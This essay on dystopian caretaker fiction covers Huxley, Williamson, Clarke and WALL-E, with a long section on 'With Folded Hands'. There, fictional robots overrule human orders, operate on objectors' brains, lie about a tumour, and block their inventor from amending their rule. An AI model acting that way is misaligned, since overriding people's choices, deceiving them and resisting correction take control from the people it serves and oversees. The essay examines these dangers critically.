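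If every standard comes from somebody's upbringing, the Savage's standards come from the reservation and have no special authority. Mond says that everyone, himself included, goes through life inside a bottle, and that an Alpha's is merely roomier. But a conditioned person's contentment is poor evidence that his life is good, because the state could have made him equally content with almost any other life. The Epsilons also have a grievance that does not depend on the Savage's standards, because technicians deprived them of oxygen as embryos and so destroyed abilities they would otherwise have had, including the ability to judge what was done to them.

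The Savage tells Mond that "nothing costs enough here" and that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to grow old and ugly, to go hungry, and to get typhoid, syphilis and cancer. After a long silence the Savage says, "I claim them all."

The Savage's reply, "I claim them all," is a magnificent line, but it answers Mond poorly. Mond has offered him freedom and disease together, and he accepts both without asking why one requires the other. Huxley's first readers had both doctors and *Othello*, so they could see that a typhoid vaccine does not stop anyone from reading Shakespeare.

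A better answer comes by accident in the next chapter, when the Savage goes to live alone in an abandoned lighthouse in Surrey. He cuts down a young ash tree and whittles a bow. After weeks of pressing switches in London, he takes intense pleasure in work that needs skill and patience, and he finds himself singing. The World State's pleasures leave this one out, though people could have it without also accepting diseases such as typhoid. But the Savage has come to the lighthouse to atone for his mother's death, and he is ashamed of having been happy. He drinks mustard and water to make himself sick, then whips himself. Sightseers arrive in helicopters to watch him do it again, and he eventually kills himself.

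### Huxley's second thoughts

In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that the Savage could choose only between an insane life in utopia and a primitive life in an Indian village that was hardly less abnormal. When he wrote the book, he had been amused by the idea that people have free will only to choose between insanity and lunacy. He also admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had often let the Savage talk more rationally than his upbringing would allow.

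If Huxley rewrote the novel, he would add a community of exiles from the World State living on the reservation. Its economy would be decentralised, following the American land reformer Henry George, and its politics co-operative, following the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. Its members would adapt technology to people rather than the reverse, and would judge every action by whether it helped or hindered them in reaching humanity's spiritual goal. The Savage would get to know this community before he saw London.

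In the same foreword Huxley wrote that his utopia, which he had placed six hundred years ahead, might arrive within a century. He argued that an efficient dictatorship would not need to coerce its people, because they would "love their servitude". This would require better techniques of suggestion, a science of matching people to jobs, a safe substitute for alcohol and eventually a system of eugenics. Economic security would have to come first, because without it nobody would come to love servitude. He returned to the subject in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), which has chapters on chemical persuasion and sleep-teaching.

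Huxley put the community of exiles into fiction in *Island* (1962), his last novel. The Portuguese research centre CETAPS notes the resemblance in its catalogue entry for Huxley's *Foreword*. The people of Pala, an imaginary island, accept modern medicine, electricity and birth control but refuse heavy industry and an army. They occasionally take a drug to see their lives more clearly, whereas Londoners in *Brave New World* take soma to forget theirs. At the end, a neighbouring dictator invades for the island's oil.

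*Island* is Huxley's benign alternative to the World State. The Palanese run their own affairs and understand the technology they use. Huxley made this society good by removing most of the comfortable dependence rather than making it benign. He also left the society unable to defend itself.

### Is the happiness too shallow to count?

Some readers think *Brave New World* has unfairly given engineered happiness a bad name. One is David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. He attacked the novel in a 2000 essay, "Brave New World?", which he later included in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017).

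In the essay's *False Happiness* section, Pearce argues that no one is entitled to judge every possible drug-based civilisation by one fictional model. Soma makes people pleasantly stupid, but he expects our descendants' well-being to come with new ideas, new kinds of selfhood and even new senses. In *Philistine* he questions whether happiness and great art are incompatible, and in *Consumerist* he calls the novel's factories and compulsory shopping quaint. He thinks the belief that a society of engineered bliss must be wrong in itself "rests on obscure metaphysics".

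Pearce is right that Huxley chose a shallow happiness, and that the novel's warning depends heavily on that choice. The book would be much harder to read as a warning if its cheerful people wrote plays as good as *Othello*. The point about art also damages Mond's case more than Huxley's, because if happy people can produce and enjoy great art, Mond had no need to ban it.

Pearce has no working example either. He says that soma is unrealistic partly because it is so easy to imagine, but a happiness that nobody can yet imagine is equally hard to assess. Deeper happiness also doesn't settle who controls the supply. The Controllers could hand out Pearce's drugs instead of soma and still decide what everyone wanted. In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, Charles McCormick looks at who uses genetic engineering and cosmetic surgery, and replies to Pearce that such technologies go to those who can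 afford them.

### Stunted people or improved ones?

The American bioethicist Leon Kass has used the novel to argue against altering human nature at all. He wrote that complete technical mastery of our own nature would almost certainly leave humanity "utterly enfeebled", and pointed readers to *Brave New World* to see how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that most people in the novel have engineered mental disabilities, and that the state discourages nearly everyone from thinking independently or even wanting to. He calls them "subhuman rather than posthuman". Bostrom favours using technology to extend human abilities, and he regards the World State as the exact opposite because it uses technology to cripple them. He would let individuals and parents choose for themselves, so that no Controller could impose one design on everybody.

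The scenes in the Hatchery support his view, since nobody there is trying to make an Epsilon cleverer or healthier than a natural human being. So does the history Mond tells, in which the public at first refused the reforms. England banned sleep-teaching, and Christian opinion kept governments from adopting artificial wombs. People accepted conditioning only after a nine-year war, an economic collapse and some massacres, so the novel gives little support to the idea that free choice leads to the same result.

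It does not rule the idea out, though. Butler's professor had described people giving up their independence through a series of sensible choices, and parents free to design their children might well choose an even temper and a talent for fitting in. Bostrom accepts that some people would choose badly, and he would respond with education and persuasion instead of a ban. This approach depends on enough people continuing to want more than contentment.

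Benito Hoover, a minor character, is a difficult case for both Pearce and Bostrom. He is an Alpha, so the technicians presumably gave him all the oxygen he needed, and people say he is so good-natured that he could have got through life without soma. When he sees Bernard looking miserable, he kindly offers him some. Bostrom could say that sleep-teaching stunted Benito too, and he may be right, but nothing in Benito's happy life would lead Benito to suspect it.

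## With Folded Hands and protection by force

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids arrive in a small town, look after people with great courtesy, and operate on the brains of those who keep objecting. Their one rule, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The people they look after are ordinary adults, whereas Huxley's technicians fit people to their lives before birth. Astounding Science Fiction ran the story in July 1947 under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

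John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, wanted his writers to ask how new technology would change everyday behaviour, according to *Doorway Into Time* (Moskowitz, 1966), an anthology that reprints the story. Williamson does this through one family, starting on the day the humanoids open a showroom.

### The free trial

Underhill sells big, clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers, and business is bad. Walking home one afternoon, he comes across a gleaming building that was not there last week. A small black robot inside greets him by name and offers a free trial. Its brochure shows a woman stooping over a stove, then lounging in a negligee while a humanoid kneels to serve her.

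The next morning another humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office. It asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service and calls this a legal formality. When he says he would rather run his own business, it answers, "You have no choice, really." At this stage the humanoids hardly need force. One of Underhill's salesmen acquires a humanoid and resigns because it has told him he need not work any more. A customer returns the android she bought a week earlier. The bank, where the humanoids have made a very large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. Before long humanoids are sitting at the bank's desks, and they file to bankrupt him in a court where every judge has a humanoid assistant.

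At home, his wife Aurora has already accepted the trial. The humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter Gay her music lesson and put up Aurora's hair. Underhill tries to persuade Aurora to send it away, but after the best dinner he can remember, he gives in as soon as he sees tears in her eyes.

So far the town is following the path that Butler's professor described, but the humanoids also force their service on anyone who declines. Underhill never signs, and they rebuild his house anyway, lifting the roof off one night while he sleeps to add a storey. The trial never ends either. On the first day the humanoid says it will leave if Aurora asks, but when she is later in tears and wants to be rid of it, it tells her that its function is to serve all men forever.

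### What the humanoids take away

A humanoid stops Underhill for running a red light and tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. At home, he cannot work the taps in his new bathroom because somebody might drown, or open the windows because somebody might fall. When he goes to the basement for his own tools, he finds the workshop locked, and a humanoid offers him equipment for shaping soft plastics instead. It has already removed his son's darts. When Underhill bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks, the humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and splinters can be harmful, and offers plastic blocks instead.

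The humanoids stop Aurora from cooking her few special dishes because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. She also loses her needlework and the car. When she turns to novels, the humanoids take those because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They take her sweets because any excess weight shortens life. Aurora's ten-year-old son, Frank, loses his football, skates and pocketknife. He runs away, but a humanoid recognises him on the road and brings him back to school.

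Each removal addresses a real danger, since people do drown in baths and wood does splinter. But the Directive sets no minimum level of risk and gives no weight to what people get from the things that endanger them. So a caretaker that follows it faithfully has no reason to stop after removing the kitchen knives, and it can overprotect people without malice or any mistake about the facts.

Gay's case is different, because nobody takes her violin. She had dreamed of being a great musician, but she gives up the violin because her humanoid teachers play better than she ever will. "It just isn't any use," she tells her father. Looser safety rules would not have kept her playing. Williamson treats her despair as a little too universal, though. Plenty of children learn an instrument knowing they will never match the best soloists, and one who played for fun might well have carried on.

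### Unhappiness as an injury

By now the humanoids have made many people miserable, and they see it as their job to fix this because they say they exist to increase human happiness as well as safety. They could relieve Aurora's unhappiness by giving back her stove, but she might then burn herself. Altering her through surgery would make her content and keep her safe, so surgery better satisfies the Directive.

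The humanoids remove people's dissatisfaction by brain surgery, whereas in "The Machine Stops" it fades through habit. Because the humanoids treat unhappiness as a symptom, nothing people feel about the arrangement can count as evidence against it.

### Why obedience loses

The Directive requires humanoids both to obey people and to guard them, without specifying which duty takes priority when they conflict. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, published in the same magazine five years earlier, put human safety first. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

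The Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives awards to fiction about freedom, put "With Folded Hands" in its Hall of Fame in 2018. Stoddard's appreciation for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, treats the story as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's work. Williamson was presumably commenting on Asimov's laws of robotics. Explicitly ranking the robots' duties, as Asimov does, would not have helped the town of Two Rivers, because Asimov also puts protecting people above obeying them.

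The humanoids still obey orders that carry no danger. When Underhill tells one to call a doctor, it replies "At your service." But almost anything a person might want to do carries some danger, so the orders they accept dwindle to requests for more service. One humanoid justifies overruling Underhill by saying that he cannot tell good from evil, and that he proved this by trying to break the Prime Directive. That argument is circular, because it treats any disagreement with the rule as proof of bad judgement.

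### Why the inventor cannot change the rule

Aurora has let the rooms over the garage to a sick old man named Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids. Sixty years earlier, on a planet called Wing IV, he published mathematics without realizing that it described a weapon. Others worked this out, and the war that followed destroyed most life there. Sledge lost his faith in people and decided to build machines that could save them from themselves. Politicians who wanted unrestricted robots for looting other planets gave him no reason to regain that faith. He built a single brain, the Central, to run every humanoid, made the Directive its foundation, and designed the system to resist human meddling.

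Sledge did not look closely at the results until a stranger crossed mountains and burning lava to shoot him. The humanoids seized the man and wheeled him off to an operating room. When Sledge saw him again, he had a silly grin and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Directive. Sledge toured the planet and found people he calls "pampered prisoners", with science forbidden, alcohol rationed and every means of suicide out of reach. He went back to amend the rule to let people risk their lives if they chose.

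Sledge had given himself an immunity, under which no humanoid could touch him or enter his rooms unless he asked. But he had ranked it below the Directive, and when he kept trying to reach the controls, the humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship. They told him that wanting to alter the Directive had made him as dangerous as any man. They also took the attempt on his life as proof that the Central needed stronger defences. They treated every challenge to the Directive as a reason to guard it more closely. Sledge then published his science on several other worlds so that people could defend themselves, but under the Directive, people who understood dangerous science needed more protection than anyone, and the humanoids always arrived too soon.

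Locking the Directive guarded against a real danger. If any government could have rewritten it, some government would have turned the humanoids into soldiers. But Sledge locked it before he had watched it operate in a single town. He could have left it open to revision for some years, or let a large majority of the people living under it change it.

Sledge's last hope is a weapon on the kitchen table that should briefly turn the seas of Wing IV into a star and destroy the Central. Underhill makes parts for it with tools they rescue from the basement. They fire it, and the humanoids across the alley go on building. One breaks down the door and explains that the humanoids have known about the project all along and have shielded the Central. They let Sledge finish because their power plants run on scarce heavy metals and his device will give them unlimited energy. He had counted on their lack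 of creativity, but it was also why they left the inventing to him.

He collapses, and the humanoid does nothing, because the danger is over and his immunity applies again. He has to renounce that immunity to get medical help. Underhill finds him in hospital the next day, cheerful, with a bandaged head, and a humanoid says it has removed a tumour that made him imagine he had created the humanoids. On the drive home, another humanoid notices Underhill shaking and asks what is the matter. He says he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

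Anyone who knows about the operations has the same reason to lie, so even a caretaker that wanted to learn whether its rule made people happy could no longer find out by asking them.

### Where the story came from and how Williamson continued it

In a 1991 interview quoted by Galaxy Press, Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations. He said it grew from a feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run", and he traced its emotional force to his own childhood. Sledge's history builds on the remark about the bomb. He creates the humanoids to make amends for a weapon he invented, and they do harm through the precautions he took because of that weapon.

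According to Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind*, the sequel appeared in *Astounding* in 1948 as a three-part serial, "...And Searching Mind", and Williamson rewrote it as *The Humanoids* (1949). In the novel, a few people with telepathic and similar powers resist the humanoids. Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Humanoids* contrasts the "chilling dystopian conclusion" of the first story with the more hopeful novel.

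Campbell had a lot to do with the change. Moskowitz recounts that Campbell fed his writers ideas and encouraged stories about telepathy and telekinesis. Williamson credited him with the idea that people with idle hands might develop their mental powers. That hope is hard to trust, because the novel's hero, a scientist who has fought the humanoids, welcomes them only after they have treated his mind. Readers who remember Sledge in his hospital bed have little reason to believe the hero.

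### Prime Intellect and life without stakes

Roger Williams put his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* online in 2002. A programmer named Lawrence builds a series of thinking machines, and in the second chapter one of the early ones holds its own against visitors who doubt that computers can think. Its successor, Prime Intellect, is bound by Asimov's laws and gains the power to rearrange matter at will. According to Goodreads' summary, it takes the laws literally, makes everyone immortal and grants every stated desire.

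Prime Intellect can therefore be far more permissive than the humanoids. It can let people keep the knives that the humanoids would take away, and undo the wounds afterwards. Caroline was dying of cancer when it saved her, but she finds no meaning in the life she has now. She has become a "death jockey", and Samuel, in a review of the novel, thinks she is a contrary person who most wants what she can't have.

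Caroline's unhappiness suggests that forbidding too much was not the humanoids' only error. She may do almost anything, but nothing she does can end her life. Actions can still have stakes without the risk of death. An immortal could spend forty years on a bad symphony or lose a friend through unkindness, and Prime Intellect could not put either right without interfering with somebody's mind or judgement. Caroline would also have died without Prime Intellect, and few people at a relative's deathbed would refuse its help. She has a stronger complaint about being unable to give up immortality than about being offered it. Neither the humanoids nor Prime Intellect allows that choice, whereas Banks's Culture lets people take risks that may really kill them.

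### Good care with no way out

Williamson took care to rule out a breakdown. The humanoids learn from the man who tried to shoot Sledge, they defeat the one weapon that might have stopped them, and even their shortage of fuel ends when they take over Sledge's device. They also mean well, by their own rule. They make no profit from their service, and the one that catches Sledge trying to destroy them speaks without malice or anger. They lie about the tumour to keep him contented.

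One could object that the humanoids were defective from the start, because Sledge wrote a bad rule and they carried it out. This is partly right. If he had managed to amend the rule, Aurora would have her stove and her novels, Underhill would have his lathe, and both could send the humanoids away. A town that kept them could still be just as dependent, with humanoids growing its food and running its bank, but most of what makes the story frightening would be gone. Gay might still have given up the violin. Her disappointment is the story's most direct evidence against dependence itself, and it is much less severe than the brain surgery in the story.

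The closest thing to an escape from the humanoids' care in Two Rivers is Sledge's apartment over the garage, which has cracked plaster, worn carpets and a creaking door that a man can open for himself. Underhill is always reluctant to leave it. The humanoids let the apartment stay that way only while Sledge is building something they want.

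## Clarke's Diaspar, a computer-run city that does not change

The people of Diaspar, in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), have lived in the same unchanging city for more than a billion years. They are healthy and cultivated, they live for a thousand years at a time, and the computer that runs their city never fails. Nobody starves them of oxygen before birth, as Huxley's technicians do to the lower castes, or locks up their tools, as Williamson's humanoids do. Clarke still treats the city as a failure, and his young hero, Alvin, leaves it and then opens it to everyone else.

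### Two versions of the city

Clarke wrote the story of Diaspar twice. The earlier version, *Against the Fall of Night*, appeared in the magazine *Startling Stories* in November 1948, after the editor of *Astounding* had rejected it. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) traces the title to the lines "What shall I build or write / Against the fall of night?" in a poem by A. E. Housman.

In the 1948 version, the people of Diaspar live so long that Alvin is the first child born there for seven thousand years. Nobody there knows how the computers or the moving walkways work. EBSCO's reference article *Against the Fall of Night by Arthur C. Clarke* describes the machine that the character Rorden uses to store information electrically, search it and print it out.

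Clarke rewrote the book partly to use what he had since learned about information processing. In the 1956 version, the computer stores both the city and its citizens. A reader of the 1948 version might expect Diaspar to break down as the machines in Forster's story did, after the people who understood them had died. The later Diaspar can restore itself from its own records whether or not anyone understands it, so Clarke had to find a problem with the city other than breakdown.

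### How the city lasts

Diaspar's founders stored the city's complete pattern in the Central Computer's Memory Banks to keep the city from wearing away, and its inhabitants from rebuilding it, over a billion years. Whenever the city departs from the pattern, the computer corrects it, so a stone step worn down by many feet would return to its original shape.

The machines contain no moving parts, so nothing in them rubs or works loose. Even the moving streets have none. Their surface is solid underfoot, but it stands still at the edges and flows faster towards the middle. Clarke is vaguer about what protects the stored pattern from decay. He calls it "eternity circuits" and more or less asks the reader to accept it.

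Alvin's elderly tutor, Jeserac, explains that the founders applied the same method to people. He says that a human being is also a pattern, and that a machine that has recorded the pattern can make the person again. Each life begins when a citizen walks out of the Hall of Creation with an adult body and no memories. Two guardians look after him for about twenty years, until memories of his earlier lives begin to return. After roughly a thousand years he deletes the memories he does not want and walks back into the Hall. The computer dissolves his body and stores his mind. Perhaps a hundred thousand years later it makes him a new body, and he begins again among different people.

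Only a hundredth of the citizens are alive at a time. This fits Jeserac's other figures, since a thousand years is about a hundredth of the full cycle. Over a billion years, each citizen would live about ten thousand times. The computer varies the intervals between lives, so the same set of people never meets twice. Jeserac is pleased with this and tells Alvin that it provides immortality without stagnation.

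Editing memories probably helps keep the city calm, although Clarke does not emphasize this. Citizens choose what to delete, and most would presumably start with whatever troubled them. Anyone who had spent a century wondering what lay beyond the walls could begin the next life with no memory of having wondered.

Daily life is pleasant. People make furniture appear by thinking of it, and nobody has to work. They have love affairs but no children. For excitement they enter "sagas", shared artificial adventures that seem completely real while they last. Jeserac studies prime numbers, looking for regularities that a better mathematician might explain. Artists exhibit new work, and if enough people vote for a piece, the Memory Banks preserve it.

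Diaspar's citizens depend on the Central Computer more completely than anyone in the earlier stories depends on a caretaker. It supplies their food and shelter, and for most of history each of them exists only as a copy in its memory. If it failed, the ninety-nine in every hundred who are in storage would die along with those living in the city. None of them could repair it. But they are still healthy, intelligent and well-mannered, so they are enfeebled in fewer ways than Wells's Eloi. They have lost the will to look outside the city, and so have no chance to find out what is there.

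### Why nobody leaves

Diaspar needs no guards because its people are afraid to leave. Alvin takes Alystra, a young woman who is in love with him, up a tower and along an air tunnel to an opening in the city's outer wall. She cannot bear to look out and flees, but Alvin enjoys the view. Gaydosik (2019) writes in *The City and the Stars*, a reference entry on the novel, that Alvin has never feared open spaces and goes to a vantage point above the walls to look at the endless sand and the night sky.

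Alvin's friends do not want to go outside even in play. The novel opens with the group playing a saga set in underground caves. Alvin ruins it by trying to reach the surface, which the others had not thought of doing and find distasteful, and they are annoyed with him.

The founders designed Diaspar's people to have this fear. It is a form of conditioning, like that in Huxley's nurseries, but it takes away much less. Huxley's Deltas are made to fear books, and so lose most of what books could have given them. Diaspar's citizens can read, calculate, paint and fall in love, but cannot bring themselves to leave the city.

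A legend makes the citizens' fear of leaving Diaspar seem sensible. They all believe that humanity once ruled the stars, that a race called the Invaders drove it back to Earth, and that the Invaders let it survive on condition that it never left again. The legend could last for a billion years without evidence because fear keeps anyone from going out to check it.

Alvin eventually learns that there were no Invaders. The people of the old Galactic Empire had tried to create a mind without a body. Their first attempt, the Mad Mind, was insane and devastated much of the galaxy before they imprisoned it in an artificial star. Their second, Vanamonde, was harmless and rather childlike. Most of humanity then left the galaxy in answer to a call from a very strange civilisation on the far side of the universe. A minority stayed on Earth and wanted nothing more to do with space or grand experiments.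 Legend placed the last battle against the Invaders at the fortress of Shalmirane, but its weapons were actually used to destroy the Moon, which was about to fall on the Earth.

The founders had lived through or inherited a real disaster, and staying inside the city for a few generations might have been a reasonable response. But they made the isolation permanent and arranged for later citizens to forget the reason for it, so those citizens could not ask whether the danger had passed.

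### The Jester and the Uniques

The founders suspected that a perfectly stable city might stagnate, so they designed two kinds of people to disturb it. In *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars*, Moylan (1977) describes both as protection against stagnation. The Jester knows the city thoroughly and causes small crises when people begin to tire of its ordinary pleasures. A Unique has no earlier lives, so he has no memories to tie him to Diaspar.

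Khedron, the Jester in Alvin's time, plays tricks that upset people for a while but leave everything as it was. Having a Jester probably makes the city more stable, because bored people get some relief without having to change anything. Khedron becomes dangerous only when he takes an interest in Alvin and shows him how to use the computer's records of the city.

The records go back to the time before the founders fixed the city in its present form. Alvin runs them backwards and discovers that Diaspar once had an underground transport system linking it to other cities. Someone sealed the terminal but left a secret entrance under the tomb of Yarlan Zey, one of the founders. Alvin gets in and finds that one line still works.

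Khedron does not go with Alvin. He enjoyed disturbing the city as long as he knew it would settle down again. When he realises that this time it may not, he walks into the Hall of Creation long before his thousand years are up and has the computer store him, hoping to wake in a quieter age.

Alvin is the first entirely new person in Diaspar for at least ten million years. Gaydosik counts only fifteen such people, called Uniques, in a billion years. Moylan calls the Unique a "built-in catalyst", meant to return Diaspar to the stars when the time is right. It seems that at least some of the founders did not fully trust their own decision and left later generations a way to reverse it.

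The Central Computer goes along with this. It lets Alvin search its records, and it later helps him with a robot he acquires on his travels. The robot's dead owner, a religious leader known as the Master, had ordered it to tell nobody anything, and Alvin cannot remove this block. The Master had also taught that beings called the Great Ones would one day return, so the computer stages an illusion of their return, which releases the robot from its orders. The robot can then pilot the Master's old spaceship, buried outside the city. In the 1948 version, Clarke solved the problem less elegantly, by having a machine build a copy of the robot without the block.

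In "With Folded Hands", Sledge made it impossible for anyone, including himself, to change his humanoids' rule. Diaspar's computer protects an equally strict and far older rule, but its makers also allowed it to help the person who would end that rule. Of the caretakers in Forster, Huxley, Williamson and Clarke, it is the only one with a built-in way to be overruled.

The Uniques are still a poor safeguard against the founders' mistakes. Fifteen in a billion years is about one every sixty-seven million years, and the fourteen before Alvin all left the city without changing it. A founder who was seriously worried about having made a mistake could easily have had the computer tell the citizens their true history every ten thousand years and ask whether they wished to continue. But the citizens would have needed to be free of their fear of leaving the city when they answered, and the city's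 design depended on that fear.

Alvin is also an odd critic of Diaspar, because the founders, or the system they set up, made him long to go outside, just as they made Jeserac content. Since both feelings were manufactured, neither is strong evidence of whether life in the city is good. Moylan makes a political version of this point. He reads Alvin as a rebel whose rebellion the society has already found a use for, and thinks the novel offers its young readers the same bargain, in which they feel defiant and then take up careers as engineers and managers.

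This does not refute Alvin's case, because some of what he discovers is true regardless of how he came to look for it. For example, there were no Invaders, and even someone who had no wish to leave Diaspar could confirm that.

### Lys

The underground line takes Alvin to Lys, a green country that mountains shield from the desert. Nobody in Diaspar knew it existed. The people of Lys conceive and raise children, grow old and die. They farm and use labour-saving machines but have rejected more advanced ones. Over the ages they have developed their mental powers instead, and they can communicate by telepathy across great distances. Alvin sees children there for the first time, and the sight moves him.

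Moylan thinks Lys is a much better society than Diaspar. He describes self-governing villages under a light central administration, each with its own goods and its own branch of learning, where people take up several kinds of work as they please. He considers Diaspar a flawed utopia and Lys "a perfectly realized one", close to what Marx and Engels hoped for. He also prefers Hilvar, the son of Lys's leader, to Alvin. Hilvar is a naturalist with a family, a lover in the next village and a place in his community, while Alvin is clever, selfish and manipulative. Moylan complains that Clarke still makes Alvin the hero, and makes Hilvar plain and mortal.

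Clarke gives Lys many of the advantages that Moylan lists, but he also shows its people hiding from Diaspar, which they have always known about. They dread the city, and they dread space travel almost as much as Diaspar's people do. At first they tell Alvin that he may stay or go home, but then they withdraw the choice because they fear what he will say there. He expects them to use telepathy to alter his mind, so he orders the robot to carry him back to Diaspar and to ignore him if he begs it to turn round.

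The fourteen earlier Uniques had stayed in Lys, which served them much as the islands serve Mond's exiles in *Brave New World*. They were comfortable and in good company, and Diaspar heard no more of them. Lys kept Diaspar closed for a very long time by giving every dissident somewhere pleasant to go, though apparently no one planned this.

Neither Diaspar nor Lys could have recovered humanity's true history alone. Alvin, restless in Diaspar, gets the ship off the ground with the help of the city's computer. He and Hilvar, who is from Lys, find Vanamonde among the stars, and only Hilvar can communicate with it because he is a telepath. The scholars of Lys then learn the history through Vanamonde, and the two societies begin to mix. Clarke seems to prefer Lys as a place to live while judging it incomplete in the same respect as Diaspar.

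Lys also suggests that Clarke is objecting to stagnation rather than to dependence on machines itself. Its people could manage without most of their machines, but their society has stopped changing too. In *Island*, Huxley had presented a similar community, small and able to understand its own technology, as roughly the answer to such dependence. Centauri Dreams calls Diaspar "a high-tech monument to stasis" and says that Clarke's characters have to overcome a kind of inward thinking. On this view, dependence on machines is only one way for a civilisation to turn inward, and farming villages can turn inward too.

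### What the charge of stagnation amounts to

The people of Diaspar are generally not bored, even if their city has stagnated. Each of them starts every life without memories and has a thousand years of friends, games and art before growing tired. Moylan quotes the narrator's phrase for their mood, "content in their eternal autumn". Artists still produce new work, and the computer always brings together a new mixture of people. Jeserac has a fair case when he says that he lives without stagnation, because within one lifetime things change about as much as they do for most people.

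History has stopped in Diaspar. A citizen who woke after a million years would find the same streets, with new neighbours and a few new works of art. Nobody could have discovered anything that changed how people lived, because the computer would restore the old pattern and the most important things left to discover lay outside the city.

The criticism that Diaspar does not change is weaker on its own than it sounds. Many real communities have kept the same customs for centuries, and outsiders do not usually think their people degraded. A good life does not become bad because someone lived much the same life before. Diaspar would be the most successful society in any of these stories if success were measured only by total years of happiness.

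The charge becomes stronger where it overlaps with two others, that the citizens are wrong about their situation and that they never had a say in it. They believe that the galaxy is hostile and that theirs is the only human settlement left. The founders decided for them a billion years ago, and people who panic at the sight of the desert are in no position to reconsider, so it would be misleading to say that they choose to stay.

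Ignorance may also make the citizens less safe. The Mad Mind is still imprisoned, and its prison will fail, though only at the end of time. The founders protected the city against wear, but citizens who know nothing about the outside could not prepare for a danger from there. Here the standing complaint overlaps with the breakdown complaint, as it did with the Machine's uncomplaining users.

Suppose the computer corrected both faults by telling everyone the truth, removing the fear and opening the tunnels, and most people then looked at the desert and went home to their sagas. Clarke would still object in part, because he believed that human beings ought to explore, and he spent much of his career promoting space flight. The novel assumes this belief more than it argues for it. Moylan attacks it as the outlook of an empire that needs new markets. His criticism fits the longing for the old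 Empire in the early chapters better than it fits the ending, in which Alvin sends the only starship away to look for the rest of humanity and stays behind to bring the Earth back to life. But Moylan has noticed a real gap, since the book offers little to persuade a reader who does not already think that a civilisation should expand.

The idea of an existential catastrophe gives the belief firmer support. For a billion years, humanity in Diaspar stayed at a small fraction of what it could have become, though no one suffered or died. If Diaspar had held all of humanity, and its people could never have started again, many people would count that as a loss on the scale of extinction. In the novel, Diaspar is closer to a very long pause, because most human beings had left long before and may have done great things elsewhere, and the Uniques gave the rest a way to start again.

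### If nobody misses it

The strongest objection to Clarke is that Alvin is the only citizen who could be said to suffer from the city's stagnation. The others do not long for the stars or feel any loss.

The fact that Diaspar's citizens don't miss the wish to leave proves rather little, because the founders made sure they wouldn't, as was also true of Huxley's Epsilons. But an Epsilon has lost most of what a mind can do, which nearly anyone would consider a grievance, while a citizen of Diaspar has lost only one wish. It is not obvious that this loss wrongs the citizen, since everybody lacks some wishes, and many people never want to climb a mountain.

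Diaspar also raises a difficulty about the people who might have existed. The city keeps reviving the same citizens and, apart from the Uniques, makes nobody new. Alvin is moved by the children in Lys, and many readers will feel that a world without children has lost something. It is hard to say who has lost it, because children who were never born cannot miss their lives and the citizens have never seen a child.

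One way to tell a real loss from a difference in taste is to remove people's fear, tell them the facts and see what they then want. Clarke comes close to this towards the end of the novel, when a psychologist from Lys uses one of Diaspar's sagas to rid Jeserac and some others of their fear of leaving the city. In the saga, Yarlan Zey gently leads Jeserac outside. Afterwards Jeserac can face the open sky, and he does not ask to have the fear back.

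This is a flawed experiment because the treatment itself alters the mind, and the people who gave it wanted a particular result. Clarke also describes the response of Jeserac, who was already fond of Alvin, but says much less about how the general population took the news. Khedron is evidence on the other side. He knew more about the city than almost anyone and understood that Alvin might succeed, yet he chose to be asleep when it happened.

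## WALL-E and the return from a life of ease

The starship passengers in Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* have lived in the care of machines for seven hundred years. They go home about a day after their captain learns that they can. The city of Diaspar, by contrast, stayed closed for a billion years until a specially made rebel opened it. Writers on AI risk use the film as shorthand for enfeeblement, though much of its plot is about people recovering from it.

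### Life aboard the Axiom

In WALL-E, by the early twenty-second century, a company named Buy n Large runs the shops, the banks, the transport and apparently the government, since an adviser addresses its chief executive as "Mr. President". Its customers have covered the Earth in rubbish, and the company sells them five-year space cruises to escape it while robots called WALL-Es press it into cubes. In its advertisement for the grandest ship, the Axiom, the company promises hoverchairs so that "even Grandma can join the fun".

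By 2805 everyone aboard the ship lies in a hoverchair that follows lines of light on the floor. The passengers are round and soft, with legs too weak to stand on. A screen floats a few inches in front of each face, and meals come in a cup. Two men discuss by screen whether to hit virtual golf balls into space, and one objects that they did that yesterday. Neither notices that they are side by side. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, passengers press a button and their suits change colour.

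A passenger named John leans too far out of his chair, falls and cannot get up. The others steer round him, and a robot tells him to keep still until another robot arrives.

The captain has almost as little to do. He asks the computer about the reactor, the food supply and the acidity of the jacuzzi, and it answers "unchanged" every time. His one real duty is the morning announcements. He has slept past noon, so he winds the artificial sun back to sunrise, and the lunch cups turn into breakfast cups. It is day 255,642, the seven-hundredth anniversary of a cruise that was meant to last five years. He starts to say how proud their forefathers would be, but trails off when he realises that everyone is doing exactly what the forefathers did.

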